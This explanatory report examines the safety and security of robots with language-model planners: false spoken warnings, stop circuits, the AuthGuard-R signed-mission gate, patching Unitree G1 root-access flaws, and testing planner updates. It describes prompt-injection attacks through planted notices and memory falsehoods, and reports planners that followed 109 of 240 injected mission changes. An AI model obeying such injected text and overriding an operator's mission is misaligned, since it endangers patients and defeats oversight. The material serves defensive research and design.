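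| Robot supporting a patient | Leaves the patient half lifted, or drops them if the power goes | Slow down, return to the nearest supported position, call staff | When the movement itself is hurting the patient, with the power still on |

The last entry is a reason not to make "finish the movement" a general rule. If the warning is that the lift is trapping the patient's arm, finishing would make the injury worse. Finishing is safer only when the end of the movement is more stable than the middle and the movement isn't the source of the danger.

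### Whoever triggers the stop chooses the moment

Whether a legged robot can stop safely depends on when it stops. A walking robot falls if it loses power, and if one foot is in the air, it generally has to put that foot down before it can stand still. Sun, Pan and colleagues (2026), in *Learning Safe-Stoppability Monitors for Humanoid Robots*, simulated emergency stops at many moments while a humanoid moved an object from a conveyor to another place. Each stop was meant to bring the robot to a standing position with its arms in a default posture. At about 28% of the moments sampled, stopping made the robot fall or hit something before it reached that position. Most often, its arms struck something while it was picking up or putting down the object.

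They also trained a monitor to predict whether a stop would succeed from the robot's current state. At one setting it recognised about 94% of both the safe and the unsafe moments. A more cautious setting caught 99.4% of the unsafe moments but wrongly rejected 38% of the safe ones, so the monitor is also subject to the trade-off between missed dangers and false alarms.

A false warning can cause injury as well as delay, especially if the attacker sends it when stopping is dangerous. A builder should design a stopping procedure that is safe at every stage of the task, or keep the robot out of positions where it can't stop safely.

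### Verifying the speaker

The April researchers proposed three remedies outside the prompt but tested none of them. One is to verify the speaker's voice before the software turns speech into text, so the planner receives a trustworthy label with the words.

The closest later test, *From Intent to Action* (Afroze, Zhang and colleagues, 2026), concerns cars. It gave five models 202 situations, each with a spoken command, the speaker's role, whether the system had authenticated the speaker, and the vehicle's state. The models chose among seven responses, including carrying out the command, asking for confirmation and starting an emergency response. GPT-4o and two Gemini models recognised all 16 emergencies, while two small Llama models missed four and eight of them. This suggests that a capable planner can use speaker labels without becoming unresponsive to danger. But a perfect score on 16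 cases is compatible with a true miss rate of up to 17%. The test also assumed that the labels were accurate and did not measure how the models respond to false warnings.

Real labels will contain errors. *AuthGlass* (2025), a paper on voice authentication for smart glasses, notes that noise and changes in a user's voice can make the system reject the right person, while recordings and artificial voices may fool it. A nurse shouting across a busy ward would probably be hard to authenticate. *From Acoustic Sensing to Physical Actions* (2026), a survey by Wang, Kang and colleagues, adds that hearing a sentence correctly doesn't establish where it came from, whether the speaker was addressing the machine or whether they had the authority to instruct it.

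Even a perfect voice check would answer the wrong question. A visitor who sees smoke is not on the staff list, but the warning is still true. Identity is more useful for deciding how long a stop should last. An unknown voice might make the robot slow down and look around, while only a verified member of staff could keep it stationary or send it elsewhere. (AuthGuard-R uses labels of this kind for changes of mission.)

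*SoK* (2025), a survey of humanoid security, describes a system that blocked unauthorised commands on a real robot and switched it to a safe mode within about 0.8 to 1.2 seconds. If the safe mode is a halt, a stranger can still stop the robot by sending an unauthorised command.

### Checking the claim against sensors

A claim about the robot's own temperature is easy to check if the software can read a thermometer. Suppose one such report in a hundred is true, and the sensor is right 99% of the time. After a normal reading, the probability that the report is true falls to

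(0.01 × 0.01) / (0.01 × 0.01 + 0.99 × 0.99) ≈ 0.01%,

which is below the 0.06% at which slowing down became worthwhile. The robot can carry on.

Sensors are less able to rule out a report that someone is lying on the floor nearby. If the camera can see only half of the places where the person might be, an image showing no one lowers the probability that someone is there from 1% to about 0.5%. The robot should still slow down and look from another angle. Sensor checks therefore work best for claims about the machine itself, and people's warnings are most valuable when they concern things the machine can't detect.

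The prompt that told planners to compare each warning with the camera image was a weak version of this remedy. It lowered the average stop rate to 30.6%, but raised InternVL3.5's rate from 45% to 71%. A separate program that compares a reading with a limit would be more predictable than a planner asked to judge plausibility, but no one has yet tested one against false warnings. Such a test seems feasible, since Tsai and colleagues note that household simulators already model heat and fire. However, the robots in a 2026 simulation contest received only colour images, depth and the positions of their own joints.

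### A stop circuit outside the planner

The last proposal is a protective stop that doesn't pass through the language model. In *Toward Certified Functional Safety for Industrial Humanoid Robots*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2026) at Siemens describe one they built around a Unitree G1 humanoid. Pressing a button or crossing a light beam makes a safety controller send a stop signal by radio, and the robot has to come to a balanced standstill. It also stops if the radio link fails.

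The team interrupted the link in four different ways, three times each, and in all 12 trials the robot was standing within 0.5 to 1.3 seconds. This is encouraging, but 12 successes are compatible with a true failure rate of up to 22%. The last part of the stopping process also depends on the robot's own balancing software, which runs on an ordinary computer without a safety certificate. A lost connection halts the robot, so anyone who can disrupt the link can reduce the time the robot is available for work. Rules for emergency stops address some of these design choices.

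A circuit like this can't evaluate a spoken warning, but it catches some dangers whether or not anyone speaks. Ignoring a true warning is then less likely to lead to injury, so the planner can require somewhat stronger evidence before acting on one.

A spoken stop command is more reliable when it bypasses the planner, which could misinterpret or reject it. In *Architecting Large Action Models for Human-in-the-Loop Intelligent Robots* (2025), a robot arm's speech software responds to a fixed stop word and keeps the arm still until someone says a release word. The stop word worked in every trial with three speakers. But unless the software also checks who is speaking, a stranger can halt the arm just as reliably.

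A better approach may be to separate the functions that a single stop command usually combines. *From Companion to Guardian* (2026) describes a four-legged robot for older people whose stop command halts movement at once but doesn't cancel an emergency alert, so a person can't silence the robot's call for help by stopping it. A request for help triggers the alert immediately, without any check, so a false request causes an unnecessary alert.

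A ward robot could apply the same idea to spoken warnings. Any voice could make it slow down, protect its load and check its surroundings, but a lasting halt would require a sensor reading, a physical button or a verified member of staff. A stranger could still cause repeated short delays. After several unconfirmed warnings in the same corridor, the robot could call a person to check the corridor rather than ignore further warnings, because the next one might be real.

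## AuthGuard-R: safe actions that nobody authorised

A false notice can send a robot to the wrong place, even if every movement on the way is safe. In *AuthGuard-R* (September 2026), Saidattu Chepuri and Vikas Srivastava describe a hospital robot that an operator sends to deliver a medicine package from Pharmacy Desk A to Nurse Station 101 before 14:30. On the way, its camera picks up a printed notice that Station 101 has closed and that all packages should go to Station 103. The planner changes the destination, and the robot can reach Station 103 without hitting anyone or breaking a speed limit.

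A guard that checks only for physical harm would approve the new route, even though nobody entitled to change the delivery has done so. The notice may be genuine or out of date, or someone who wants the medicine may have put it up. Carrying the wrong package or switching on a video camera that the task doesn't need can also be safe, but the operator never authorised either action.

AuthGuard-R treats the planner as a source of proposals. The planner can work out how to carry out a task, but it can't change the task.

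### Two gates and a signed mission

Every proposed action has to pass two gates before the robot moves. The safety gate checks whether the action is physically acceptable in the current surroundings. The authorisation gate checks whether the action belongs to a mission the operator has signed.

To create a mission, software converts the operator's sentence into a structured form. A language model may help fill it in, but a conventional program checks it and the operator has to confirm it. "Bring the package to the office" is too vague on its own, so the form must identify one package and one office. The form also names the robot and lists the permitted actions, objects and areas, the numerical limits, and the expiry time.

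The software then computes a hash, a short fingerprint of the form, and signs it with the operator's secret key. The gate holds the matching public key, which can verify a signature but can't create one. If someone changes 101 to 103 in the form, the hash changes and the signature no longer matches.

Suppose the planner proposes the new destination at 14:10. The gate would find the following.

| Check | Signed mission | Proposed action | Result |
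|---|---|---|---|
| Signature | Operator's key | Mission unaltered | Pass |
| Time | Before 14:30 | 14:10 | Pass |
| Robot | This robot | This robot | Pass |
| Object | The medicine package | The medicine package | Pass |
| Area | Public corridor | Public corridor | Pass |
| Destination | Station 101 | Station 103 | Fail |
| Source of the destination | Operator | Text seen by the camera | Fail |

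One failed check is enough to reject the action. The robot may then stop, ask the operator or wait for a new signed mission.

The checks that pass here matter in other cases. Checking the robot's identity prevents someone from using a mission issued for a small cart to command a robot with a strong arm. *ARC* (2026), a proposal for governing autonomous robots, similarly ties each permission to one robot, one class of task and one site. AuthGuard-R also gives each mission a number that is never reused and keeps a register of finished missions, so nobody can submit a finished mission again. For risky actions, such as entering a restricted area, the mission can require a supervisor's approval as well as the operator's.

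### Where each value came from

Every value that reaches the planner carries a provenance label recording how it entered the system, such as through the operator, a trusted sensor, the camera or the microphone. The label doesn't show whether the value is true. Each field of the mission has its own rule for which sources may change it. Only an operator or supervisor may change the destination, while a trusted sensor may update the robot's position. Camera text, overheard speech, stored memories and the planner's own output may inform the plan but can't alter the mission.

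The survey *Security of Foundation-Model-Powered Embodied Agents* (2026) calls this problem "semantic authority", meaning what a piece of text is permitted to modify. A filter for malicious wording can't solve it, because the notice about Station 101 uses ordinary wording. In *AI Agents May Always Fall for Prompt Injections*, Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian (2026) created 4,200 pairs of emails that differed in one clause, with one email in each pair claiming an official approval. Two prompt-injection detectors scored 0.43 and 0.59 at telling them apart, on a scale where 0.5 is chance.

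Showing the labels to the planner isn't enough either. Motwani (2026), in *Ask, Forget, Repair*, tested six models as office assistants that remembered details from documents, some of which contained planted falsehoods. Without a defence, 2% to 93% of the planted falsehoods later caused a wrong action, depending on the model. Visible labels reduced this to 1% or less for four models, but left it at 15% for GPT-6.1 Terra and 67% for Llama 4 Maverick. When software outside the model enforced the labels, no planted falsehood succeeded unless the simulated user approved it. The planted texts were simple, so a determined attacker might do better against the models that relied on visible labels.

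*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* (2026) points out that labels are hard to maintain because a language model mixes everything it reads. When the planner writes "Station 103", the words don't show whether they came from the notice or the operator. In the AuthGuard-R tests, the test software assigned the labels. Labels hardly matter for the destination, because the gate can compare the proposal with the signed value wherever the proposal came from. They matter more for facts the mission can't fix in advance, such as whether a door is closed.

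Storage can also make the labels wrong. When Motwani's software merged a user's statement with an untrusted note on the same subject, the combined entry became untrusted, and the more careful models asked the user for the same detail again. A robot's world model should therefore keep separate entries for the operator's statement that Station 101 is open and the notice that it has closed.

The gate records each decision, the reason for it and the sources involved. Each record's fingerprint incorporates the previous one, so altering an old record changes every later fingerprint. Someone could still replace the whole log, so the gate periodically sends the latest fingerprint to a separate trusted service. Records made since the last transfer don't have this protection. Staff could use the log to trace an attempted delivery change to a notice and then look for that notice, but the log can't prevent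 an attack.

### What the proofs cover

The main proof concerns an attacker who controls the planner and all untrusted inputs but doesn't have the operator's key. It shows that

P(the gate accepts an unauthorised action) ≤ P(forged signature) + P(two missions with the same fingerprint found).

With sound cryptography, both probabilities on the right are negligible. But the proof assumes that the program comparing actions with the mission never makes a mistake, and that the attacker can't tamper with the gate or the software that estimates the robot's state. The attacker therefore has to break the cryptography or exploit a fault in one of these parts, and ordinary faults occur in them.

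Another proof puts the probability that anyone can reuse a finished mission at exactly zero, assuming the register never loses its record of that mission. If the system restores an old copy of the register after a crash, a finished mission may become valid again.

The proofs do not cover errors in perception. If the location software reports Room 101 while the robot is in Room 103, the gate can approve a handover in the wrong room. A wrong label on the package can also lead the gate to approve a handover it should refuse. Chepuri and Srivastava also prove that if the safety gate correctly recognises what is safe, every action that passes both gates is safe and authorised.

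The proofs also take the written mission as given. If the operator confirms the wrong station, the gate will enforce that mistake. In a similar error during testing, a mission allowed the robot to return to base but left out the intended condition that its battery be low, so the gate accepted a return it should have rejected. When Chepuri and Srivastava added the condition and replayed the action, the gate rejected it.

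### 240 attacks, seven harmless actions

Chepuri and Srivastava tested the gate with two language models that are now old, Claude Haiku 4.5 and Qwen2.5 7B. In each trial, an untrusted source supplied text meant to change part of the signed mission. Half the trials used fixed wording, and in the other half a second model revised the text after receiving the planner's reply.

| Planner | Wording of the attack | Planner followed it | Gate rejected the result |
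|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Fixed | 11 of 60 | 11 of 11 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | Revised | 12 of 60 | 12 of 12 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Fixed | 50 of 60 | 50 of 50 |
| Qwen2.5 7B | Revised | 36 of 60 | 36 of 36 |

Together, the two planners followed 109 of the 240 injected changes, and the gate rejected all 109. The planners differed greatly in how often they followed the changes, which is a good reason not to rely on the planner for authorisation. The perfect rejection rate is less surprising, because the gate compares each action with fixed values, but it shows that the software made these comparisons correctly in the tested cases.

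The evidence that the gate lets legitimate work through is much weaker. All 240 trials were attacks. A separate test included seven harmless, hand-written actions, and the gate accepted all of them. That result is compatible with a true false alarm rate of up to 35%. The gate rejects any action with a missing or ambiguous field, so it might, for example, block a permitted action that a planner describes in an unexpected way.

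No robot moved in these trials, even in simulation. Chepuri and Srivastava have yet to connect the gate to a full simulator or to ROS 2, a widely used software framework for robots, so nobody knows how well the gate works with long errands, repeated changes of plan or errors in locating the robot.

A later design, for a very different machine, has some of the missing simulation tests. *From LLM Plans to Authorized Motion* (Heydari Shahna, Park and colleagues, 2026) describes an authorisation gate for an excavator that takes orders from a language model. The gate accepted all 120 harmless test cases and allowed no unauthorised action in 552 attacks. Its checks took a median of 0.5 milliseconds, so the delay from such a gate can be negligible when it doesn't have to wait for a person's approval. But a stricter version, which required the machine to be exactly where it was when the action was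 approved, rejected 24 of the 120 harmless cases because of a 4 mm drift.

Heydari Shahna and colleagues also tested what happens when an operator withdraws permission during an action. If the gate checked permission only at the start, the excavator could tip its full load, up to 1.23 cubic metres of soil, onto a site that had just closed. When the gate checked every 10 milliseconds, the excavator tipped at most 0.33 cubic metres after the site closed, and none if the site closed before tipping began. The simulator paused the machine while the software calculated how to stop, which typically took about 0.14 seconds, so a real excavator might spill somewhat more. A hospital robot also needs checks throughout a delivery, because an operator may cancel it after the robot has set off.

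### When the notice is true

A signed mission protects mission integrity, meaning the task stays as the operator approved it. The drawback is that circumstances change and some notices are true.

| | Robot obeys and goes to Station 103 | Robot ignores the notice and goes to Station 101 |
|---|---|---|
| **Notice is true** | The medicine reaches a nurse. Reliable, but anyone could have written the notice | The medicine arrives at a closed station. Secure, but the delivery fails |
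| **Notice is false** | The medicine goes where an attacker wants. Neither secure nor reliable | The medicine arrives as ordered. Secure and reliable |

Adapting to a true notice is reliable behaviour, and refusing a false one is secure behaviour. A robot that obeys every notice is right only in the top row, where the notices are true, and one that ignores every notice is right only in the bottom row. As with spoken warnings, a robot can't be right in both rows if true and false notices look the same.

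*Human-like Navigation in a World Built for Humans* (Chandaka, Wang and colleagues, 2025) shows the value of adapting. Its robot system reads signs and asks people for directions, which saves it from searching large parts of an unfamiliar building. Some hospital robots avoid the conflict by doing without this ability. *Impact of smart and digital transformation on pharmacy intravenous admixture services* describes a delivery robot that follows preprogrammed routes to whichever department staff select on its screen. This should prevent false notices from redirecting the robot, but it also means the robot won't change course in response to true ones.

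Average results can make obedience look better than it is. Suppose a delivery to a closed station counts as a loss of 1, medicine given to the wrong person counts as a loss of 20, and one notice in a thousand is false. The expected loss per notice is 0.001 × 20 = 0.02 if the robot obeys every notice and 0.999 if it ignores them all, so a reliability engineer would choose to obey. But once people learn that the robot follows notices, someone may start putting up false ones, and obeying becomes the worse choice when more than one notice in 21 is false. An attacker can also wait to put up a false notice until a delivery is worth stealing.

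Builders also cannot assume that models will ignore unauthorised signs. *LIBERO-VIFO* (Qian, Yan and colleagues, 2026) tested seven models that control a robot arm directly. Each was given a spoken or written task and a visual cue pointing to a different task. None ever completed the task shown by the cue. However, even when told to follow the cue, the best model succeeded in only 61% of trials, so the models may have been unable to obey it rather than correctly refusing to. Better models might obey unauthorised cues more often.

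Chang, Xue and colleagues (2026), in *If you're waiting for a sign... that might not be it!*, tested both rows of the table. A sign reading "turn right" may direct a car around a roadblock or over a cliff. They found that six existing defences lost many helpful signs. Their own defence, which separates reading the scene from deciding what to do, kept more than 95% of helpful signs and let about 3% of misleading ones succeed.

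That result seems to avoid the conflict, but their helpful and misleading signs called for different actions. A helpful sign might mark a microwave as out of use, while a misleading one might call for a harmful action. But a false notice about Station 101 can match a true one word for word. Abdelnabi and Bagdasarian argue that, in such cases, no fixed rule can block every false claim without also blocking some true ones. Their argument is informal, but it fits the table. The solutions therefore rely on something the notice can't supply, such as a signature, an earlier decision by the operator or a strictly limited set of emergency actions.

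### Asking the operator to sign a change

The robot can report the notice and wait for the operator to sign a new mission to Station 103. The gate then treats the change like any other order, and a false notice fails if the operator checks it. This is the most flexible solution, because the operator doesn't have to foresee the problem.

Asking people causes delays, as well as the other drawbacks shown in CATWAY's loss matrix. In Motwani's tests, the software asked the user once about each legitimate fact from an outside document and stored the answer. These questions affected 14% of requests when nobody was attacking. But the facts in the tests never changed, whereas a nurse station may close and reopen several times in a week.

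Requests also tend to arrive together. Suppose ten robots are heading for Station 101 when it closes at 14:20, and the operator needs 90 seconds to check and sign each change. The tenth robot gets its answer at 14:35, five minutes after its mission expired. The operator could confirm all ten changes at once if the software then created a separate signed mission for each robot.

Something similar happened to driverless taxis in San Francisco in December 2025, when a power cut disabled traffic lights across much of the city. According to Waymo's *Autonomously navigating the real world* (2025), its cars crossed more than 7,000 dark signals in one day, but they sometimes sent staff requests to confirm what to do. These requests created a backlog, and the slow responses added to the congestion.

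Asking the operator can also fail, because an operator in the pharmacy may know no more about Station 101 than the robot does. If the operator believes a false notice and signs, the robot receives an authorised order based on a false claim. In Motwani's tests, when the simulated user approved half of the planted values it was asked about, up to 15% of attacks succeeded even though the software enforced the labels. A request to change a delivery should therefore show that the claim came from a notice, and the operator should check it with the ward. A hospital could also let ward managers sign closures themselves, which would save a step but create more keys for someone to steal or misuse.

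### Approving alternatives in advance

The operator can sign a mission that allows delivery to Station 101 or Station 103. The robot can then adapt without asking anyone. After the power cut, Waymo similarly gave its cars more information about outages so that they could cross junctions with unlit traffic lights more decisively.

This removes the delay only for changes that someone foresaw, and it lets an attacker choose among the listed destinations. If the mission lists both stations without conditions, a false notice can send the medicine to either one, which may be acceptable if both have a nurse who can receive and secure it. A longer list gives the attacker more options, so the operator should include only destinations that would be acceptable even if an attacker picked them.

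Adding a condition to the mission can give attackers fewer ways to redirect the robot. For example, the mission might allow Station 103 only if the hospital's own computer system reports that Station 101 has closed. A printed notice alone then can't redirect the robot, but an attacker who can alter that system still can. The robot will also ignore a true notice if staff put it up before updating the system.

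Endorsement is a more general method from security engineering. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* describes it as treating selected untrusted data as trusted for a defined purpose. For example, the operator could let text seen by the camera determine which of two approved stations the robot uses, but never change the package, the route's permitted area or the time limit. At worst, a false notice would then send the robot to the other approved station.

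How much such controls reduce the number of completed tasks depends on their design. *The LLMbda Calculus* (2026) reports that a software agent completed half as many banking tasks when the policy checks of CaMeL, a defence that tracks where data came from, were switched on. An agent built with a different method always kept its checks on and completed about as many tasks as CaMeL did without them. Both results concern software, so a hospital would have to measure how much the controls reduce its own completed deliveries.

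### A narrow emergency exception

Aviation has rules for situations that leave no time to get authorisation. Under eCFR's *§ 91.123 Compliance with ATC clearances and instructions*, a pilot may deviate from an air traffic control clearance only with an amended clearance, in an emergency, or in response to a collision-avoidance warning. FAA's *Emergency Procedures* (2015) adds that the pilot may deviate only as far as the emergency requires, and must notify the controllers as soon as possible and obtain an amended clearance.

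AuthGuard-R can include a similar exception for a few actions that are authorised in advance, such as stopping, releasing dangerous force, returning to a marked safe position or calling for help. The robot can take these actions without waiting for approval. But someone who can fake an emergency can interrupt the delivery, much as a stranger can with a false spoken warning. Such an exception can also easily become too wide. In the tests, a missing low-battery condition let the robot return to base without good reason.

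Hospitals already have exceptions that people use too often. Many patient record systems let staff open a file in an emergency without the usual permission. *Artificial Intelligence–Based Framework for Analyzing Health Care Staff Security Practice* cites a Norwegian study in which staff opened about half of 100,000 patient records this way. Medicine cabinets often have an override that skips the pharmacist's check. *Benefits and challenges associated with implementation and ongoing use*, a review of research on these cabinets, found that nurses frequently use the override when nothing is urgent. Queues at the cabinet are one reason. Staff who have to wait too long for a signed change to a robot's mission may likewise start declaring emergencies to avoid the wait.

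A robot's emergency exception can be narrower than a nurse's because the robot doesn't have to complete the task. The exception can let the robot stop, move out of the way or return the medicine to a secure place, but never deliver it to a new destination. A false emergency then causes a delay instead of a theft. But if a patient at Station 103 urgently needs the medicine while the operator is unreachable, the robot will refuse to go there, so a member of staff has to be able to unlock the robot and carry the package.

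## Flaws in Unitree's G1: access control, software updates and repeated safety testing

AuthGuard-R's proofs assume that nobody can tamper with the gate or with the software that tracks the robot's position. In August 2026, the security researcher Olivier Laflamme published flaws that gave strangers this kind of control over the G1, a commercial humanoid robot from the Chinese company Unitree. Fixing such flaws means changing software that has already been tested for safety, so it can be hard to repair a robot quickly and still keep it fully tested.

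### Control beneath the planner

Laflamme described two flaws that each give an intruder root access, meaning unrestricted control, to the computer that runs the robot's movement. One requires access to the robot's local network, and the other works from Bluetooth range without a password. INCIBE, Spain's national cybersecurity agency, lists the Bluetooth flaw's severity as 7.7 out of 10 in *CVE-2026-76640* (2026) and the network flaw's as 8.7 in *CVE-2026-76639* (2026). It lists both as affecting the G1 EDU with firmware up to version 1.5.2. Unitree sells the G1 and the G1 EDU as separate models, and according to The Hacker News' *Two Unitree G1 EDU Humanoid Robot Flaws Enable Root RCE* (2026), nobody has confirmed whether Unitree's other robots share the flaws.

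*Hack One Robot, Reach the Next* (Paganini, 2026) quotes Laflamme's list of what an intruder could do to the G1, which weighs about 40 kg. The list includes spying through the cameras and microphones, replacing the robot's AI models, tampering with its perception and movement, and disabling collision detection and other safety checks. Laflamme also showed that one compromised G1 could compromise another, but tested this with only two robots in one room.

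The severity scores don't account for the danger to people nearby. VulnCheck's advisory for the network flaw rates the effect on the robot's own data and functions as high and the effect on anything beyond the robot as none. A hospital that ranked repairs by this score would give the robot no higher priority than an office server with a similar flaw, even though the robot can walk into a patient.

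Guards such as RoboGuard and AuthGuard-R can't stop an intruder who controls the movement computer, because the intruder can command the legs directly without proposing a plan. The guard might approve "wait by bed 4" while the robot walks down the corridor. The intruder could also send the guard false positions, so that its log shows the robot waiting.

A separate stop circuit helps only if it works without the compromised computer. The Siemens stop for the G1 relies on the robot's own balancing software. If that software runs on the movement computer, the intruder may be able to make the robot ignore the stop signal. Cutting the power would still stop the robot, but it would fall.

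### What Unitree fixed

Unitree made the first repair in its cloud service, which had given a robot's secret key to any logged-in customer. Since July 2026, the service has checked that the robot belongs to the customer's account. This stopped Laflamme's Bluetooth demonstration from working without any change to the robots, but it left the faults in the firmware.

When Laflamme published the flaws on 27 August, owners had no confirmed firmware version that fixed either of them. Modern Robotics & A.I.'s *Hacked robots and AI codebreakers* (2026) reports that Unitree released version 1.5.5.0 on 1 September and that it is said to block the Bluetooth attack. Laflamme has not checked the update, and it is unclear whether it also fixes the network flaw. Laflamme praised Unitree for responding quickly, and the company paid a reward for the reports.

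Similar flaws had been reported earlier. In September 2025, IEEE Spectrum's *Exploit Allows for Takeover of Fleets of Unitree Robots* described a Bluetooth flaw that gave attackers complete control of four Unitree models, including the G1. Still, the company has not neglected security entirely, since *The Cybersecurity of a Humanoid Robot* (Mayoral-Vilches, 2025) found sophisticated defences in the G1 as well as critical weaknesses.

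Many robots never get even a partial repair. Modern Robotics & A.I. describes a new public database in which only 127 of 255 records of robot flaws (49.8%) have confirmed evidence of a fix, compared with 90% for AI software. Some of the other robots may have received a fix that nobody recorded.

### Patch now or test first

The cloud repair did not change the robots' software, so earlier safety tests still applied. New firmware can change how a 40 kg robot keeps its balance, and a mistake in it could injure someone even if no one attacks the robot.

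Suppose the risk of a successful attack on a robot is *a* per day, and repeating the safety tests takes *T* days. An untested update has a probability *q* of containing a dangerous fault, and the tests find a share *c* of such faults. If an attack and a fault would do equal harm, testing first is better when

*aT* < *qc*.

With *a* = 0.1%, *T* = 10, *q* = 2% and *c* = 75%, waiting adds a risk of about 1% and testing removes a risk of 1.5%, so the hospital should test first. If publication of the flaw doubles the daily risk of attack, waiting adds 2% and the hospital should install the update at once. But if keeping the robot out of public areas removes four-fifths of that risk, waiting adds only 0.4% and the hospital should test first. It then gives up some of the robot's availability during testing in exchange for security and a tested update.

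Nobody has measured these probabilities for humanoids, but the inequality is still useful because it shows that faster tests and temporary restrictions both reduce the risk of waiting. European law is also starting to require security updates, so makers can't always keep a tested version unchanged.

### Staged release, rollback and separate safety code

In a staged release, the operator updates a few robots first and watches them. A small first stage limits the damage from a bad update but can easily miss rare faults. Suppose a hospital group updates five of its 100 robots and watches them for a week, and the new version has a fault that appears once in 100 robot-days. The chance of seeing the fault in those 35 robot-days is 1 − 0.99³⁵, or about 30%. Meanwhile, the other 95 robots still have the security flaw. Finding the fault with 95% probability takes about 300 robot-days, which means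 60 days with five robots or six days with fifty.

Rollback, which means returning to the previous version when an update malfunctions, also brings back the security flaw that the update fixed. An attacker may try to make a robot reinstall an old version for that reason. Blocking old versions prevents this, but it also stops the operator from undoing a faulty update. The maker can solve the problem by adding the security fix to the old version as well, but must then test and maintain two versions.

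Whichever method the operator chooses, the robot has to distinguish a genuine update from a forged one. NVD's *CVE-2026-1442* (2026), a record in the US vulnerability database, warned in February that outsiders could alter Unitree's firmware updates and its products would accept them. The problem appeared to affect everything the company then sold. Encryption protected the updates, but outsiders could obtain the key. A digital signature like the one on AuthGuard-R's missions would help if the maker kept the signing key off the robots. Without one, a system that installs updates automatically can spread an attacker's version as quickly as a genuine fix.

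Separate safety code reduces the need for repeated tests. A builder can put the speed and force limits in a small program on its own processor, between the movement computer and the motors, so that repairing the chatbot leaves the program unchanged. The program could also keep enforcing its limits after an intruder took over the movement computer. In the G1, by contrast, flaws in wireless set-up and a chatbot service allowed control of the legs. This design requires extra hardware and tests of the connection between the safety processor and the movement computer. The limits must also allow the fast steps that the robot sometimes needs to avoid falling.

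Regression tests check whether a change has broken something that worked before. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) recommends automatically rerunning a fixed set of core tasks and past failures whenever the model, prompt or supporting documents change. The tests check for broken constraints, such as weakened refusals, rather than differences in wording.

Repeating safety tests thoroughly is expensive. To show with 95% confidence that a failure occurs in fewer than one run in 1,000, a builder needs about 3,000 runs without a failure. In *Democratizing Robot-Use Agents*, by Yuan, Zuo and colleagues (2026), one attempt at a simulated robot-arm task cost $1.09 with the open-weight model Qwen3.8-Flash-Next and $21.29 with GPT-6 Astra, so 3,000 attempts would cost about $3,300 or $64,000. On a physical robot, 3,000 ten-minute runs would take 500 hours, or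 about three weeks of continuous work. A builder could afford 100 tests for every update, but a robot that passed them all could still fail in about 3% of runs.

### When the supplier changes the planner

A hosted planner runs on the supplier's computers, so it can change without the hospital installing anything. *Silent Updates* (Abraham and Bucknall, 2026) examined nine companies that host their own models. Five of them document version names that a customer can "pin", so that the name keeps referring to the same model. The supplier can point other names to new models. For example, DeepSeek's "deepseek-chat" covered ten releases in nineteen months.

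Pinning a model version isn't enough, because a supplier can still change the filters or hidden instructions around the model. None of the nine companies gives outsiders a way to verify that the model they are using is the one tested in the published safety evaluation. This reflects the companies' choices more than technical limits, since the hosting company Replicate identifies each deployed version by a fingerprint of its contents.

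Suppliers also retire models. Anthropic withdrew Claude 3 Haiku from its own service in April 2026, but Amazon's hosting service listed it for another 143 days. A hospital that used the model through Amazon had more time to test a replacement.

Newer models usually do better on robot tasks. In simulated tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-5.6 Sol completed 19% of tasks, GPT-6.1 Sol 38% and GPT-6 Astra 47%. The Qwen 3.5 to 3.7 models completed none, while Qwen3.8-Flash-Next completed 25%. But the recent GLM-5.3 Flash also completed none, and in *RoboWits* (2026), a planner using Gemini 3 Pro did about as well as one using the much older GPT-4o.

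An updated model can score higher overall and still fail on cases that the old one got right. *No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (2026) calls each such failure a "negative flip". Suppose the old planner handles 950 of 1,000 test orders correctly. The new one fails on 19 of those but succeeds on 39 of the 50 that the old one got wrong. Its score rises from 95% to 97%, but staff had learned to rely on the 19 orders that now fail. If the hospital added extra checks only where the old planner was weak, no extra check will catch these failures. As the paper's title indicates, no single signal predicts which cases will flip.

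The best measured regression rates come from other work. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments* (2026), models judged how relevant documents were to a search. Replacing Gemini 3.7 Flash with 3.8 Flash caused regressions in 2.3% of cases with one prompt, and a second prompt produced much higher rates for nearly all model families. Returning to the older model after a successful upgrade could cause more regressions than the upgrade had. Staff who have adapted to a new planner may therefore encounter unfamiliar errors after a rollback.

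*Test Before You Deploy* (2026) found that the output format changed between versions of Claude, which could break a robot's action translator. One function that Claude Sonnet 4 wrote also passed every test one day and failed one test the next. The paper suggests that the supplier may have made an unannounced change, but random sampling could also explain a single case.

The robot comparisons give only averages, so the rate of negative flips in planners is unknown. Such flips can be dangerous. In the fire scenario used by Han and colleagues, a newer Gemini model sometimes failed to choose the exit that its predecessor had always chosen.

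### Testing each new version of the planner

*RADE* (2026) proposes measuring the share of test requests on which two versions choose different outcomes, such as acting, refusing or asking a person:

*D* = P(outcome of old version ≠ outcome of new version).

If, out of 1,000 orders, the planner now refuses 20 that it used to carry out and carries out 10 that it used to refuse, *D* is 3%. The builder can inspect those 30 orders to judge whether the changes are good, which *D* doesn't measure. *D* also doesn't count orders that the planner still carries out but now at the wrong bed, so the builder still has to check each plan for correctness.

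*A Tutorial on Autonomous Fault-Tolerant Control Using Knowledge-Grounded LLM Agents* (2026) recommends recording the exact model version with every decision and replaying recorded faults before accepting an update. A separate validator decides whether the new answers are acceptable.

*Recursive Governance* (2026) proposes suspending an agent as soon as its model version changes, until it passes its tests again. This protects against untested behaviour but greatly reduces availability. If a new version arrived every two months and testing took three weeks, the robot would be out of service for about a third of the time. With a pinned version, the hospital could keep using the old planner while it tested the new one. A supplier that allows pinning and gives early notice before retiring a version therefore helps with both safety and availability.

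### A hosted planner or one on the robot

| | Hosted by a supplier | On the robot |
|---|---|---|
| Delay | Adds network time, but can use a larger model | No network time, but a weaker computer |
| Lost connection | No new plans | Planning continues |
| Exposure | Needs an outside connection, and data leave the building | Can work offline, but an intruder on the robot can replace the model |
| Repair | Supplier can fix all customers' planners at once, sometimes without telling them | Changes only when the operator installs an update, so flaws may remain for longer |

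Running the planner on the robot doesn't necessarily finish the job sooner. In tests by Yuan and colleagues, GPT-6 Astra took 43 minutes to reach a level of progress that took Qwen3.8-Flash-Next 96 minutes. The tests compared models rather than where they ran, but a robot's own computer limits the choice of model. Qwen3.8-Flash-Next has 125 billion parameters, which take up about 63 GB of memory even at four bits each. The 27-billion-parameter version needs about 14 GB, but it completed 8% of tasks, compared with 25% for the larger model.

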